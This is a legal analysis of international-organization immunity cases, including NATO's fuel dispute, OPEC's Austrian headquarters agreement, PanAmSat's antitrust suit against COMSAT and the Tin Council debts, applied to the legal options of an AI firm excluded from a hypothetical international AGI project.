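The Supreme group of companies supplied fuel for the NATO mission in Afghanistan. In 2015 it sued NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, known as SHAPE, and a subordinate headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands, alleging that they had not paid all they owed. According to the Rechtbank Limburg (2017), the local Dutch district court, Supreme had charged a price per litre for the fuel plus a surcharge for other costs. The surcharge was in dispute. A question in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, referred to a NATO counterclaim of more than $700 million for overcharging.

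Dutch law governed the contracts, but they named no court and did not provide for arbitration. A later agreement let Supreme take its remaining claims to a working group, whose members all came from the two headquarters it was accusing. In February 2017 the Limburg court decided that this was not a reasonable alternative and set NATO's immunity aside. According to Kelley Drye's *Dutch Courts Give Judgment on Immunities of NATO Supreme Headquarters*, the court was struck that a similar contract with another supplier did provide for arbitration under the International Chamber of Commerce. Having agreed to arbitration there, NATO would have had difficulty arguing that it was incompatible with its work.

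A Dutch appeals court reversed the decision in December 2019. Gulati (2020), in *The SHAPE v Supreme Litigation*, summarized the court's reasons and disagreed with most of them. The court held that an organization has absolute immunity for its official activities, and that buying fuel for a mission with a UN mandate was an official activity even though the contract was commercial. The court considered it irrelevant that individual countries might have no immunity if they bought fuel in the same way. Nearly the same comparison with countries decided OSS Nokalva's case, with the opposite result.

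The appeals court also thought Supreme could turn to the working group or sue the countries that had taken part in the mission. Gulati objected that the working group was not independent, and that suing several countries separately could lead to contradictory judgments without NATO itself being held accountable. He suspected the court was less demanding because Supreme was an experienced company that had signed the contracts voluntarily.

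Any further appeal would go to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had upheld immunity in all nine cases that Henquet identified up to 2022. Lower Dutch courts quite often denied immunity when plaintiffs had no alternative. A company may therefore win in a lower Dutch court and gain some bargaining power, without having good prospects in the Supreme Court.

Supreme had also obtained an order freezing money in a SHAPE account in Belgium. SHAPE challenged the order by invoking a separate immunity that protects property from seizure. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which had to consider whether EU rules on civil and commercial cases applied to it.

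### The auditor who challenged OPEC's treaty with Austria

The test has had its greatest effect in Austria, where the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has its headquarters. OPEC dismissed an internal auditor in 2017. The Vienna labour court twice rejected the auditor's lawsuit because OPEC's headquarters agreement gives it immunity from all legal process. The auditor then asked the Austrian Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the agreement. The auditor could do this because the European Convention on Human Rights has constitutional rank in Austria.

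The auditor won on 29 September 2022. According to Janig's *X v. OPEC* (2024), the court had been able to review treaties since 1964 and had received almost thirty challenges, but had never before declared any part of a treaty unconstitutional. The court found that OPEC's employees had no reasonable alternative to going to court. According to the auditor, the only internal remedy was to complain to the secretary general, who had ordered the dismissal and did not have to consult anyone else or give reasons. The court also struck down the rule against delivering court papers at OPEC's premises, since a right to sue would be of little use to employees if they could not serve OPEC.

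The Austrian government had argued that OPEC would be immune anyway under customary international law, the unwritten rules arising from the consistent practice of states. The court answered that customary law does not oblige Austria to give immunity to an organization it does not belong to when employees have no other remedy. Janig found this framing peculiar because it required proof of immunity in one very specific situation instead of proof of an exception to a general rule. The Dutch appeals court had taken nearly the opposite approach. It found that no treaty gave the NATO headquarters immunity from suit, and relied on custom alone.

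The court ended the immunity at once for the auditor but kept the provisions in force for everyone else until 30 September 2024, to give Austria and OPEC time to negotiate. Without a new agreement, OPEC would lose its immunity from suit in Austrian law altogether, not only in claims by employees. The two sides were working on an amending protocol when Janig wrote, but it is unclear whether it was ready by the deadline.

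The pressure had already changed some practices. In 2020 OPEC's members amended its statute to provide for "appropriate modes of settlement" of employment and other private-law disputes, although the staff rules containing the new procedure are not public. A 2021 Austrian law lets the government grant immunity only as far as human rights obligations permit, with particular attention to whether people have an effective remedy. Austria had also amended its agreement with the OPEC Fund for International Development, a separate organization, to provide for arbitration with private parties. If an AI body had its seat in Vienna, the Austrian government would probably insist on similar terms, and an outside company would have more legal options there than in Geneva.

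### Sumukan and the organization's own tribunal

An alternative procedure can be fair on paper and still go wrong. Sumukan, a small London technology company, agreed to show the government of Namibia its software for auctions and online tenders. The Commonwealth Secretariat, the London-based organization that serves the Commonwealth countries, funded the project, which had a fee of £15,000. After some staff changes at the Secretariat, the two sides fell out over unpaid fees and over who owned the software, which Sumukan said it had never sold.

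The Secretariat has immunity under a British statute of 1966, so the dispute went to its own arbitration tribunal. In February 2005 three arbitrators decided that the Secretariat owned the software. Sumukan went to the English courts, arguing that the tribunal was not independent and had denied it a fair hearing under Article 6. In 2007 Mr Justice Colman called the tribunal's reasoning "open to serious doubt", but held that he could not correct it. Parliament had granted the immunity in clear terms, and the tribunal's rules excluded any appeal to the courts.

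Sumukan succeeded in challenging the tribunal's composition. The Court of Appeal found that one of the arbitrators had not been properly appointed, which made the whole award void. The English courts were willing to review whether the tribunal had been formed according to the rules, though not whether its decision was correct. The ruling removed the award against Sumukan but did not establish that Sumukan owned the software.

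The software companies OSS Nokalva and Sumukan had rather similar complaints, but OSS Nokalva could take its case to an ordinary court, while Sumukan first had to go to arbitrators chosen under the other side's rules. A company negotiating with an AI body should therefore ask for an outside institution, such as the International Chamber of Commerce, to appoint the arbitrators.

### A supplier with a contract and a competitor without one

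All of these companies had a contract with the organization, or at least a dispute that began with one. The contract matters because ESA's treaty provides for arbitration of disputes over written contracts and requires suitable arrangements for disputes with staff, but anyone else whom the agency harms has to find a member state willing to bring the claim before an international tribunal. If an AI body copied these rules, an excluded American firm would depend on its own government, which might be leading the project. A firm from a country outside the project would need the government of a member state to take an interest in its claim.

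A waiver in someone else's contract would not help the firm either. ESA accepted New Jersey's courts only for disputes "arising out of this Agreement". The corresponding-benefit test limits even the claims of people who do business with an organization. Judge Cooper discussed an earlier case in which a consultant could sue the Inter-American Investment Corporation for his pay, but not for defamation or interference with his business, because those suits brought the corporation no benefit. OSS Nokalva's interference claim survived because it concerned the misuse of software that ESA had licensed. A competitor complaining of lost customers would have no licence to tie its claim to, and would have to show that the organization's dealings with other companies were both commercial and unlawful.

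In Europe, the lack of a contract would make it harder for the firm to claim access to a court. Article 6 gives access only for the determination of a civil right, so the firm would need at least an arguable right under national law. Supreme could rely on an unpaid bill and the programmers on a German statute, but a firm that merely wished to be included might have nothing comparable. If it did have a right, for example under competition law, the lack of a contract would help, because nobody could say that it had signed away its access to a court or knowingly accepted a poor procedure, as judges said of the contractors who dug CERN's tunnel.

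The court would then ask whether the firm had a reasonable alternative, and would probably look for another defendant. The Strasbourg judges pointed Waite and Kennedy to the agencies that had hired them out, and noted that the Srebrenica families still had a claim against the Netherlands. The Dutch appeals court told Supreme to sue the countries whose troops had used the fuel. An excluded firm should likewise expect the court to tell it to sue the member states, or the companies that carry out their policy.

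## PanAmSat and INTELSAT: a shut-out competitor sues a member instead

In 1989 PanAmSat, a small American satellite company, sued COMSAT, the private company that represented the United States in INTELSAT. INTELSAT, PanAmSat's rival, was a treaty organization that carried about two thirds of the world's transoceanic telephone, data and television traffic. PanAmSat believed that INTELSAT's members had agreed to keep it out of the market, but it did not sue INTELSAT itself or any government. This is the existing case most similar to one an excluded AI firm would bring, because PanAmSat was a competitor without a contract and was complaining about the exclusion itself.

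*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, tentatively proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries that are essential to making AI chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work inside it. A developer that failed to get a contract would be worse off than PanAmSat, because PanAmSat's own government wanted it to compete.

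### How INTELSAT worked

In the early 1960s the US government wanted to bring satellite communications to developing countries before the Soviet Union did. It expected that AT&T, the American telephone giant, would otherwise build a system only for rich countries. Congress therefore created COMSAT in 1962 to set up a global system with other countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). COMSAT had private shareholders, but the President chose three of its fifteen directors. Eleven countries formed INTELSAT in 1964 on interim terms, and permanent agreements took effect in 1973. By 1991 INTELSAT had 119 members.

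Each member government had a seat in INTELSAT's Assembly of Parties and named a "signatory", often its national telephone authority, to invest in the satellites and run the service at home. The signatories had their own meeting, and their representatives sat on the Board of Governors, which set prices and approved large purchases.

COMSAT was the American signatory, and in that role it took instructions from the State Department. It also had an ordinary business as a common carrier, a company that carries traffic for the public, and was the only company that sold INTELSAT capacity to American telephone companies. The lawsuit came to depend on whether COMSAT had acted as a signatory or as a common carrier.

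### The consultation on economic harm

INTELSAT's founders wanted a single global system, but the 1973 agreement included a procedure for setting up separate ones. Under Article XIV(d), a member whose companies wanted to offer international service on separate satellites had to consult INTELSAT first. The new satellites had to be technically compatible with INTELSAT's and could not cause it "significant economic harm". For a purely domestic system, the Board of Governors checked only technical compatibility.

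A company could not go through this procedure itself; its home government had to take the proposal to the Assembly, where the other members had an interest in protecting their investment. There was also no clear test for harm. *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson, 1985) reported that INTELSAT's own consultants admitted the criteria were muddled. INTELSAT approved a European regional system, apparently because the European telephone ministries had declared that they would use no satellites at all unless they could have their own, but it discouraged Indonesia from starting a regional satellite news service.

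A company that passed the consultation still needed landing rights, a country's permission to send a satellite signal into its territory. It usually had to get them from that country's signatory or with its help. PanAmSat therefore had to ask INTELSAT's part-owners, one country at a time, for permission to compete with INTELSAT.

The founders of an AI body might well adopt a similar rule, for example by letting private companies train a large model only if the members agreed that it would do no harm. If "harm" included lost sales for the body, the members would be deciding whether to allow competition with their own project.

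### The signatories' resolution

In 1983 several American companies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites, for permission to launch their own systems. Orion, a start-up with no satellites and no known customers, was the first. PanAmSat followed with a plan to serve Latin America.

In April 1984, while the applications were pending, INTELSAT's signatories resolved unanimously not to make any arrangements that might lead to rival systems carrying traffic to or from their countries. COMSAT voted in favour, although the State Department had it present a statement explaining why the United States supported separate systems. The signatories reaffirmed their opposition in 1985 and 1986. COMSAT's president told Congress that the resolution expressed the frustration of America's partners and was not a decision to form a boycott.

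President Reagan decided in November 1984 that satellite systems separate from INTELSAT were "required in the national interest", but he attached conditions. The new companies could not connect to the public telephone network, at least one foreign country had to authorize each system, and the United States would consult INTELSAT before the FCC gave final approval. PanAmSat met these conditions and in June 1988 launched the first commercial satellite outside INTELSAT for international communications. By 1991 it had passed consultations for service to Britain, Germany, Ireland and several Latin American countries.

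PanAmSat still thought it had lost customers because of the resolution. Under American antitrust law, some agreements among competitors not to deal with a rival are illegal even without proof that they damaged the market. Plaintiffs rarely find such an agreement in writing, but PanAmSat had the official minutes.

### The suit against COMSAT

PanAmSat and its founder, Reynold Anselmo, sued COMSAT in federal court in New York in July 1989 under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. They accused COMSAT of joining a boycott with the other signatories, delaying consultations, setting prices without regard to cost and buying excess satellite capacity. They also accused COMSAT of acts of its own, such as refusing to do business with PanAmSat, telling potential customers that PanAmSat would not finish its consultations in time, and opposing a tax deferral for Anselmo. On the same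 facts, they claimed that COMSAT had unlawfully interfered with their customer relationships.

As a private company, COMSAT had no immunity of its own, so it relied on INTELSAT's 1976 headquarters agreement with the United States. Paragraph 16 of the agreement protects INTELSAT's officers and employees, and "the representatives of the Parties and of the Signatories", from suits over what they do in their official capacity. In September 1990, Judge John Keenan accepted that COMSAT was one of these representatives and dismissed the case.

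Keenan added that PanAmSat should also have sued INTELSAT, its member states and the other signatories. An American court can dismiss a case if it would be unfair to continue without someone the plaintiff cannot bring in. The appeals court did not rule on this point, but the same objection would be a serious danger to an AI firm that sued one member to get around the body's immunity. In *Republic of Philippines v. Pimentel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a court must normally dismiss a case that could injure the interests of an absent foreign state that is immune and has a serious claim of its own. The AI body and its foreign members would argue that this rule covers them too.

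PanAmSat appealed on the wording of paragraph 16. COMSAT was a signatory, and the paragraph mentions only the representatives of signatories. PanAmSat argued that if the drafters had wanted to protect the signatories themselves, they would have written "the Parties, the Signatories, and their representatives". The surrounding paragraphs also seem to concern individuals.

Judge Jon Newman of the Second Circuit conceded that these arguments had "some force" but rejected them in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (1991), which takes its name from an earlier name of Anselmo's business. He noted that under INTELSAT's founding agreement, members were to give appropriate immunities to signatories as well as to their representatives. On PanAmSat's reading, INTELSAT, the member states and the individual delegates would all be immune, but COMSAT would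 not, and nobody seemed to have intended that. PanAmSat itself had repeatedly called COMSAT "the United States representative" in its complaint. Finally, Congress had required COMSAT to take part in INTELSAT under government instructions, and could hardly have expected it to do so "at its own antitrust peril".

The strongest text against COMSAT was in the 1962 Act that created it, which required its activities to be "consistent with the Federal antitrust laws". The judges applied this clause only to COMSAT's work as a common carrier. They pointed out that Congress had mainly worried that the telephone companies that would own shares in COMSAT would use it against their competitors. This reading is debatable because the clause has no such limit, but it shows how far a court may go to protect a company's work for an international organization.

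COMSAT's immunity did not extend to its ordinary business, so the judges allowed PanAmSat to rewrite its complaint. They warned it not to "dress up" its old allegations. Accusing COMSAT of acting alone instead of with others would not help, because COMSAT could also act alone as a signatory. PanAmSat had to find something unlawful that COMSAT had done as a common carrier.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Jam* has not weakened COMSAT's immunity, because that immunity came from the headquarters agreement and not from the IOIA. The judges in PanAmSat's case applied the agreement without asking whether Congress first had to enact it. A plaintiff could raise this question today, as the doctors did successfully about the WHO's constitution in their suit against PAHO. But paragraph 16 of the agreement is a much more definite rule than the WHO constitution's promise of "necessary" immunities.

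A company that trained models for an AI body would have a weaker claim to this protection than COMSAT had, because it would not vote or negotiate on behalf of a government. If the company also sold the models to American customers, an excluded competitor could argue that those sales were the company's own business, like COMSAT's sales to telephone companies. The company would reply that it should not face antitrust liability for following the members' instructions, and Newman's opinion would partly support that argument.

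### Why PanAmSat could not use the resolution

In its new complaint, filed in November 1991, PanAmSat no longer claimed damages for the resolution itself and cited it only as evidence that COMSAT and the foreign telephone companies had conspired in their ordinary business. It repeatedly stated that COMSAT had done everything "outside of its capacity" as a signatory. Keenan let this complaint go ahead in 1993. He also rejected COMSAT's argument under the act of state doctrine, which stops American courts from judging the validity of a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. A year later he refused to let PanAmSat add seventeen foreign defendants, fifteen of them INTELSAT signatories, partly because it asked so late.

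The two sides exchanged more than 330,000 pages of documents, and PanAmSat could question COMSAT's staff about the company's ordinary business. But the judge supervising the exchange of evidence would not let PanAmSat ask about the resolution. PanAmSat also wanted to question Richard Colino, who had worked for COMSAT and then headed INTELSAT from 1983 to 1986. The judge let it ask him only about COMSAT's work as a common carrier.

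PanAmSat objected that the signatories' meetings had become a "duck blind" from which to plot illegal conduct. It also drew a legal analogy to lobbying. Lobbying the government does not violate American antitrust law, even when a company does it to hurt a competitor, but courts sometimes admit the lobbying as evidence of the company's motive for other conduct. PanAmSat asked the court to treat the resolution the same way.

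Judge Keenan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications v. Comsat Corp* (1996). He reasoned that a company that lobbies is protected only from liability, while a signatory has a much broader immunity from "suit and legal process", which also prevents its official acts from being used as evidence. He said the executive branch should judge whether COMSAT had behaved properly at INTELSAT's meetings, and added that the answer might be different in a criminal case.

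Without the resolution, PanAmSat had to prove the conspiracy from the companies' behavior. An antitrust plaintiff needs evidence that tends to rule out independent action, and a foreign telephone company could have its own reasons for not wanting a new competitor. Keenan found that PanAmSat had not even shown a pattern of similar refusals. He ruled for COMSAT on every claim without a trial.

PanAmSat appealed only the rulings on the resolution. It lost again in May 1997, when the Second Circuit adopted Keenan's reasoning in a very short opinion, *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation*. By then the case had lasted almost eight years, and Anselmo had died.

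It is unclear whether the resolution would have changed the result, since the rest of the evidence was weak. But the ruling on evidence may hurt an excluded AI firm more than the ruling on immunity. The firm's best proof of a plan to exclude it would probably be the minutes of the AI body's meetings. Even if the firm had a copy and sued a company that had no immunity for its ordinary business, a court that followed Keenan could refuse to consider the minutes.

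### How the market opened

PanAmSat had launched its satellite more than a year before suing. The company owed its place in the market to Reagan's decision, which it and the other applicants had won by lobbying.

INTELSAT had lobbied too, spending $2 million in 1984. It argued that losing its monopoly would raise the cost of using its satellites by 15 to 36 percent, and that competition would end the uniform prices that benefited some sixty countries. The Commerce and State departments still favoured competition, and Congress endorsed Reagan's conditions in a 1985 law. One member of the House of Representatives had proposed that INTELSAT's decisions in consultations bind the United States, but the House removed that provision before passing his proposal. INTELSAT's other members could do little about the American policy, because roughly half of INTELSAT's traffic began or ended in the United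 States.

INTELSAT kept its privileges for another decade and a half. At a hearing in March 1999, printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 376, Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2002), Senator Conrad Burns presented a bill to end the immunities of both INTELSAT and COMSAT. The bill, known as ORBIT, set 2002 as the date for privatizing INTELSAT and used access to the American market as an incentive. PanAmSat's general counsel testified. Vonya McCann of the State Department said no law was needed because INTELSAT's new director general had already committed to full privatization by 2001.

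Congress passed the ORBIT Act anyway in March 2000. The act removed COMSAT's immunity as a signatory, except when COMSAT was carrying out specific written instructions from the US government. It applied only to future conduct, so it came too late for PanAmSat's claims. In 2001 INTELSAT transferred its satellites and business to a private company, which did not have the organization's privileges and which bought PanAmSat in 2006.

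The Act probably sped up a change that was already under way. According to Forethought, INTELSAT became a private company largely because rich countries had stopped supporting it. Competition had forced it to cut prices in those countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant it had to cut them in poorer countries too, where it would otherwise have charged much more. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to use satellites to win other countries' goodwill.

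An excluded AI firm could lobby as PanAmSat did, but it would have a harder case to make. A second frontier developer might threaten the purpose of the AI body, whereas INTELSAT stood to lose income from a second satellite company. Forethought's plan gives the project a monopoly so that it has time to slow down when development becomes dangerous. A President who accepted that reasoning would be unlikely to declare that competitors are in the national interest.

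### The Tin Council and the debts of its members

PanAmSat sued over the actions of a member's representative, whereas the creditors of the International Tin Council tried to make the members pay for what the organization itself had done.

The Tin Council was a London-based organization of 23 states and the European Economic Community. It tried to keep the price of tin stable by buying the metal when it was cheap and selling it when it was expensive. In 1985 it ran out of money and defaulted on large debts to banks and metal brokers. The creditors had valid contracts, but the Council could not pay, so they sued the member states in the English courts.

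In *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that the member states would have had no immunity if they had owed the creditors money, because the contracts were commercial. The creditors lost because the members did not owe them money, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989).

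The creditors had argued that "International Tin Council" was only a name under which the member states traded together. Lord Templeman answered that a British order of 1972 gave the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate", which made it a separate legal person, like a company. The creditors also argued that the members had guaranteed the Council's debts, or that the Council had signed the contracts as their agent. But the members had not signed the contracts, and in English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it. The 1972 order let the Council make contracts on its own account.

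Finally, the creditors argued that international law makes states liable for the debts of an organization they create, unless its treaty clearly excludes this. Templeman found no plausible evidence of such a rule. Even if it existed, English courts could not enforce it, because they do not enforce treaties or obligations between states unless Parliament has made them part of British law. He also pointed out that in England the creditors could effectively collect only from the British government, which would have had to pay everything and then ask the other members for their shares.

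Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He recalled that in 1944 a minister had assured Parliament that UNRRA, the wartime relief agency, would accept arbitration in its contracts and pay what it owed. Griffiths believed the members should fund the Council's debts in proportion to their contributions, but thought only diplomacy could achieve this. In 1990 the members settled for £182.5 million, much less than the creditors had claimed.

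The Dutch appeals court suggested that NATO's fuel supplier sue the member states instead of the organization, but this ruling shows that such a suit can fail even if the states have no immunity. An excluded AI firm in England would have to show that a member had itself done something unlawful, such as ordering cloud companies to turn the firm away, because Britain would not be liable simply for a decision of the AI body.

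### Leaked documents from an organization's archives

The Tin Council's collapse also led to a dispute over its papers. Two private companies wanted to use Council documents in a lawsuit between them, and the Council intervened to stop them. It claimed that some of the documents had been stolen, or that outsiders had obtained them by bribing or deceiving its staff, according to a summary of the House of Lords decision in *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd* (1988). The 1972 order gave the Council's archives the same inviolability as an embassy's.

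The companies argued that inviolability only stops the host government from seizing or searching documents, so even a thief could use them in court. Lord Bridge disagreed because inviolability was meant to keep the communications private, and courts would defeat that purpose if they let someone use papers that a staff member had passed on without authority. This protection applied only if the recipient knew that the staff member had no authority to hand over the document.

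The UK Supreme Court confirmed this reading in *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018) and set two limits on it. Former inhabitants of the Chagos Islands were challenging a British marine reserve and wanted to use a leaked American diplomatic cable about the islands. Lord Mance held that a document is protected only while it belongs to the archive, and that it can lose protection if it becomes widely public. The challengers could use the cable on both grounds. The US embassy in London had sent it to Washington without any known restriction on its use, and it had probably leaked from Washington or from another recipient. Two British newspapers had published it.

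If an employee of the AI body secretly gave an excluded firm the minutes of a meeting, an English court would probably not admit them. The firm's chances would improve if newspapers had published the minutes, or if the body had sent a copy to a member government without restrictions and that copy was leaked. A careful organization would therefore mark the copies it sends to members as its own property and limit what members could do with them.

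American judges might be stricter. Keenan excluded the resolution because of what COMSAT was doing when it voted, even though everyone in the case knew what the resolution contained and PanAmSat had not stolen it. Publishing a document would not prevent a judge from excluding it on the same ground.

### Suing one's own government over a ban

An American AI firm facing a domestic ban, as under the MAGIC proposal, could sue the US government, but the government has its own immunity and can be sued only with its consent. Congress has given that consent in several statutes, each for particular kinds of claims.

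The most useful law is the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a company ask a court to set aside a federal agency's decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal powers. The court can block the decision but cannot award damages. The agency must normally produce the record behind its decision, so the firm might learn more than PanAmSat did, although the government would try to keep classified material out. The Act does not cover the President's own decisions, but the firm could usually sue the agency that carried them out.

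The firm would need a different claim to recover money. Under the Tucker Act, it could seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims if the government had broken a contract with it or taken its property. It would struggle to show that a ban on large training runs took its data centres, since it could still use them for other work. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims based on discretionary policy decisions or interference with contract rights, much like the FSIA exception for wrongful acts. The firm also could not bring an antitrust claim, which was PanAmSat's main claim, because the federal government is not subject to the antitrust laws, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *U.S. Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004).

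The firm's prospects would depend a good deal on whether Congress or an agency imposed the ban. If Congress had passed it, the firm would have to argue that the law was unconstitutional, and courts rarely strike down economic regulation. If an agency had imposed it under an older statute on exports or national emergencies, the firm could argue that Congress never gave the agency that power. A court that agreed could block the ban without deciding anything about the AI body.

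## Antitrust suits against OPEC: when courts decline to judge governments

OPEC, the oil producers' organization, has no immunity under the IOIA because the United States is not a member. An AI body that the United States stayed out of would be in the same position unless Congress passed a special law for it. Even so, Americans have been suing over OPEC's production limits since 1978 and have never won a judgment that lasted, either because they could not deliver the court papers properly or because judges decided that the dispute was one for diplomats.

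### The machinists' union against thirteen governments

Five oil-producing countries founded OPEC in 1960, and by 1978 it had thirteen members. They agreed on production limits and on how much each government would earn per barrel. In December 1978 the International Association of Machinists, an American labor union whose members objected to the price of gasoline, sued OPEC and all thirteen states for price-fixing under the Sherman Act. The union sought damages and an injunction.

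None of the defendants appeared. That usually lets a plaintiff win by default, but the FSIA requires a plaintiff suing a foreign state to prove its case anyway. Judge Andrew Hauk in Los Angeles therefore published a list of questions for anyone who could help, appointed two experts and held a trial over four days and evenings. He gave the US government a chance to comment, but it did not.

The union lost on nearly every point in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Intern. Ass'n of MacHinists v. Org'n of Petroleum* (1979). Judge Hauk dismissed OPEC at the outset, after the union admitted that it had no legal way to serve it with court papers. He also rejected the claim for damages, because antitrust law normally lets only direct buyers recover an overcharge, and by his count the union was eight steps removed from the states that sold the crude oil. An excluded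 AI firm would not have this problem, since it would be suing over its own lost business.

The request for an injunction against the member states depended on whether their activity was commercial. The union called it price-fixing, which companies do for profit. Hauk thought the high price was only a result of the countries' control over output. One of his experts, the economist Morris Adelman, had testified that this control let the OPEC countries raise or lower prices at will. Hauk therefore described the activity as a state setting the terms on which oil leaves its territory, which he considered a power of government. The United States had supported UN resolutions on each state's right to control its natural resources. Texas and other American states had restricted oil production in the 1930s to support prices, and Congress had helped them enforce the limits.

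The union replied that an agreement among several countries was still a commercial conspiracy, even if each country could lawfully limit its own output. Hauk found it "ridiculous" to suggest that an activity changes its nature because countries agree on how to carry it out. This principle can also help plaintiffs. The Third Circuit later used similar reasoning against the European Space Agency, seeing no reason why states should gain protection by acting together.

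Hauk gave two more reasons for dismissing the case. He held that foreign states are not "persons" who can be sued under the Sherman Act, although the Supreme Court had recently allowed them to sue under it. He also blamed American regulations and a shortage of refineries, rather than OPEC, for most of the rise in gasoline prices.

### Why the appeals court gave a different reason

The union appealed and lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. OPEC* (1981), but the judges deliberately left open whether the member states were immune. The union had found a weakness in Hauk's reasoning, because he had stressed how much the OPEC countries depended on oil revenue even though an activity's purpose is irrelevant under the FSIA. Judge Choy thought this concern belonged under the act of state doctrine, the rule against judging a foreign government's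 official acts within its own territory. In his view, courts applying that doctrine do consider motives, so they should be cautious when a state acts in the public interest, even if the act looks commercial.

Choy then explained why caution required dismissing the case. An injunction would in effect order foreign governments to change how they used their own oil. A ruling that OPEC's conduct was legal could also do harm by strengthening OPEC's position if Congress or the President later condemned that conduct. There was also no international consensus against cartels that a judge could apply.

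The two courts therefore disagreed about whether commercial activity could have saved the suit. Under Hauk's approach, a plaintiff who showed that the OPEC states were simply selling oil would have overcome their immunity. The Ninth Circuit would have dismissed the suit "regardless of any commercial component". Its approach could also protect a private company, which has no immunity, if the case against it required a court to judge a foreign government's acts. But Choy's test required courts to balance considerations, so a dispute that mattered less to foreign relations might have gone ahead.

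### The limits of the act of state doctrine

Two unanimous Supreme Court opinions have since changed how courts interpret both immunity and the act of state doctrine, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* points out. Antonin Scalia, who had argued against the union before he became a judge, wrote both. One was *Weltover*, the case about Argentina's bonds, which made Hauk's emphasis on oil revenue even harder to defend.

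The other opinion, *W.S. Kirkpatrick & Co. v. Environmental Tectonics Corp.* (1990), narrowed the act of state doctrine. Nigeria's defence ministry had hired Kirkpatrick to build a medical centre for its air force. According to *International Commercial Bribery and the Act of State Doctrine*, a comment on an earlier ruling in the case, Environmental Tectonics had bid substantially less for the contract and began to investigate. It then sued Kirkpatrick for bribing Nigerian officials. Kirkpatrick argued that the case would force an American court to find that a foreign government had acted corruptly.

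The Supreme Court let the suit continue. It held that the doctrine applies only when a court must decide whether a foreign government's official act is valid. Environmental Tectonics had to prove the bribes, but it did not need a ruling that Nigeria's contract was void. The possibility of embarrassing Nigeria was not enough reason to refuse to hear the case.

*Kirkpatrick* undermines much of what the Ninth Circuit wrote about diplomacy, but it might not have saved the union's suit. One could argue that a judge can find OPEC's agreement illegal under American law without declaring any Saudi production order invalid. The opposing argument is that the agreement consists of those orders, so a judge cannot condemn it without condemning them. An excluded AI firm would be safer bringing a claim like Environmental Tectonics's, for example that a rival had bribed officials to get a place in the project.

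### An injunction that depended on the mail

Prewitt Enterprises, a gas station owner in Birmingham, Alabama, briefly won an injunction against OPEC itself. It asked a federal court to stop OPEC's production agreements, and the court clerk sent the complaint to OPEC's headquarters in Vienna by registered mail. OPEC's staff stamped it as received and passed it to several departments, but the Secretary General decided to ignore it. The judge then ruled for Prewitt by default. He found that OPEC's conduct cost the United States about $80–120 million a day, and he barred OPEC from making or carrying out price-fixing agreements for a year.

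At that point OPEC sent lawyers to Alabama, who persuaded the judge to cancel his order and dismiss the case because Prewitt had not served OPEC properly. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Prewitt Enterprises, Inc. v. Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries* (2003). Both sides agreed that neither the FSIA nor the IOIA applied to OPEC, so the court used the ordinary rules for serving a foreign association, which do not allow service by mail where the foreign country's law forbids it. OPEC's headquarters agreement, which is part of Austrian law, prohibits serving legal papers at the headquarters without the Secretary General's express consent. Other Austrian rules require papers from abroad to go through the foreign ministry.

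OPEC had read the complaint, but a court gains power over a defendant only through valid service or the defendant's consent. The judges also refused to allow service by email or fax, which they thought would be an affront to Austrian law. OPEC escaped an American lawsuit because of an agreement with Austria to which the United States was not a party.

Freedom Watch, a conservative campaign group, sued OPEC in Washington in 2012 and tried to deliver the papers by hand. By OPEC's account, the group's lawyer gave them to an Austrian police officer at the reception desk. In *Freedom Watch, Inc. v. Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries* (2014), the D.C. Circuit agreed with the Eleventh Circuit that this kind of service was invalid, but told the trial judge to consider allowing service on OPEC's American lawyers instead. The judge refused to allow it, and the group lost its final appeal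 in 2016. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) argued that he was wrong to rely on OPEC's headquarters agreement with Austria at that stage. Judges may authorize any method of service that no "international agreement" prohibits, and in the blog's view that phrase refers to the treaty obligations of the United States.

OPEC's defence may be weaker today. In the auditor's case, the Austrian Constitutional Court struck down the ban on serving papers at OPEC's headquarters. Unless Austria and OPEC agreed on a replacement before that ruling took full effect, plaintiffs may now only need to go through the foreign ministry. Austria also joined the main treaty on serving papers abroad in 2020, though it can still refuse requests that would infringe its sovereignty.

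The founders of an AI body would probably want similar protection, which is common in headquarters agreements. The Organization of American States has it in Washington, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has it in Rome. But American rules also allow a plaintiff to serve a foreign association through an officer or manager in the United States, so an AI body with a sales office in California would be easier to serve than OPEC was.

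### Suing the oil companies instead

Several gasoline retailers avoided these problems by suing oil companies with American subsidiaries. The defendants included Saudi Aramco and Citgo, which belonged to Venezuela. Others were at least partly private, such as Motiva, which Shell half owned, and the Russian company Lukoil. The retailers accused the companies of helping OPEC's members fix prices, and some wanted the foreign companies to sell their American subsidiaries.

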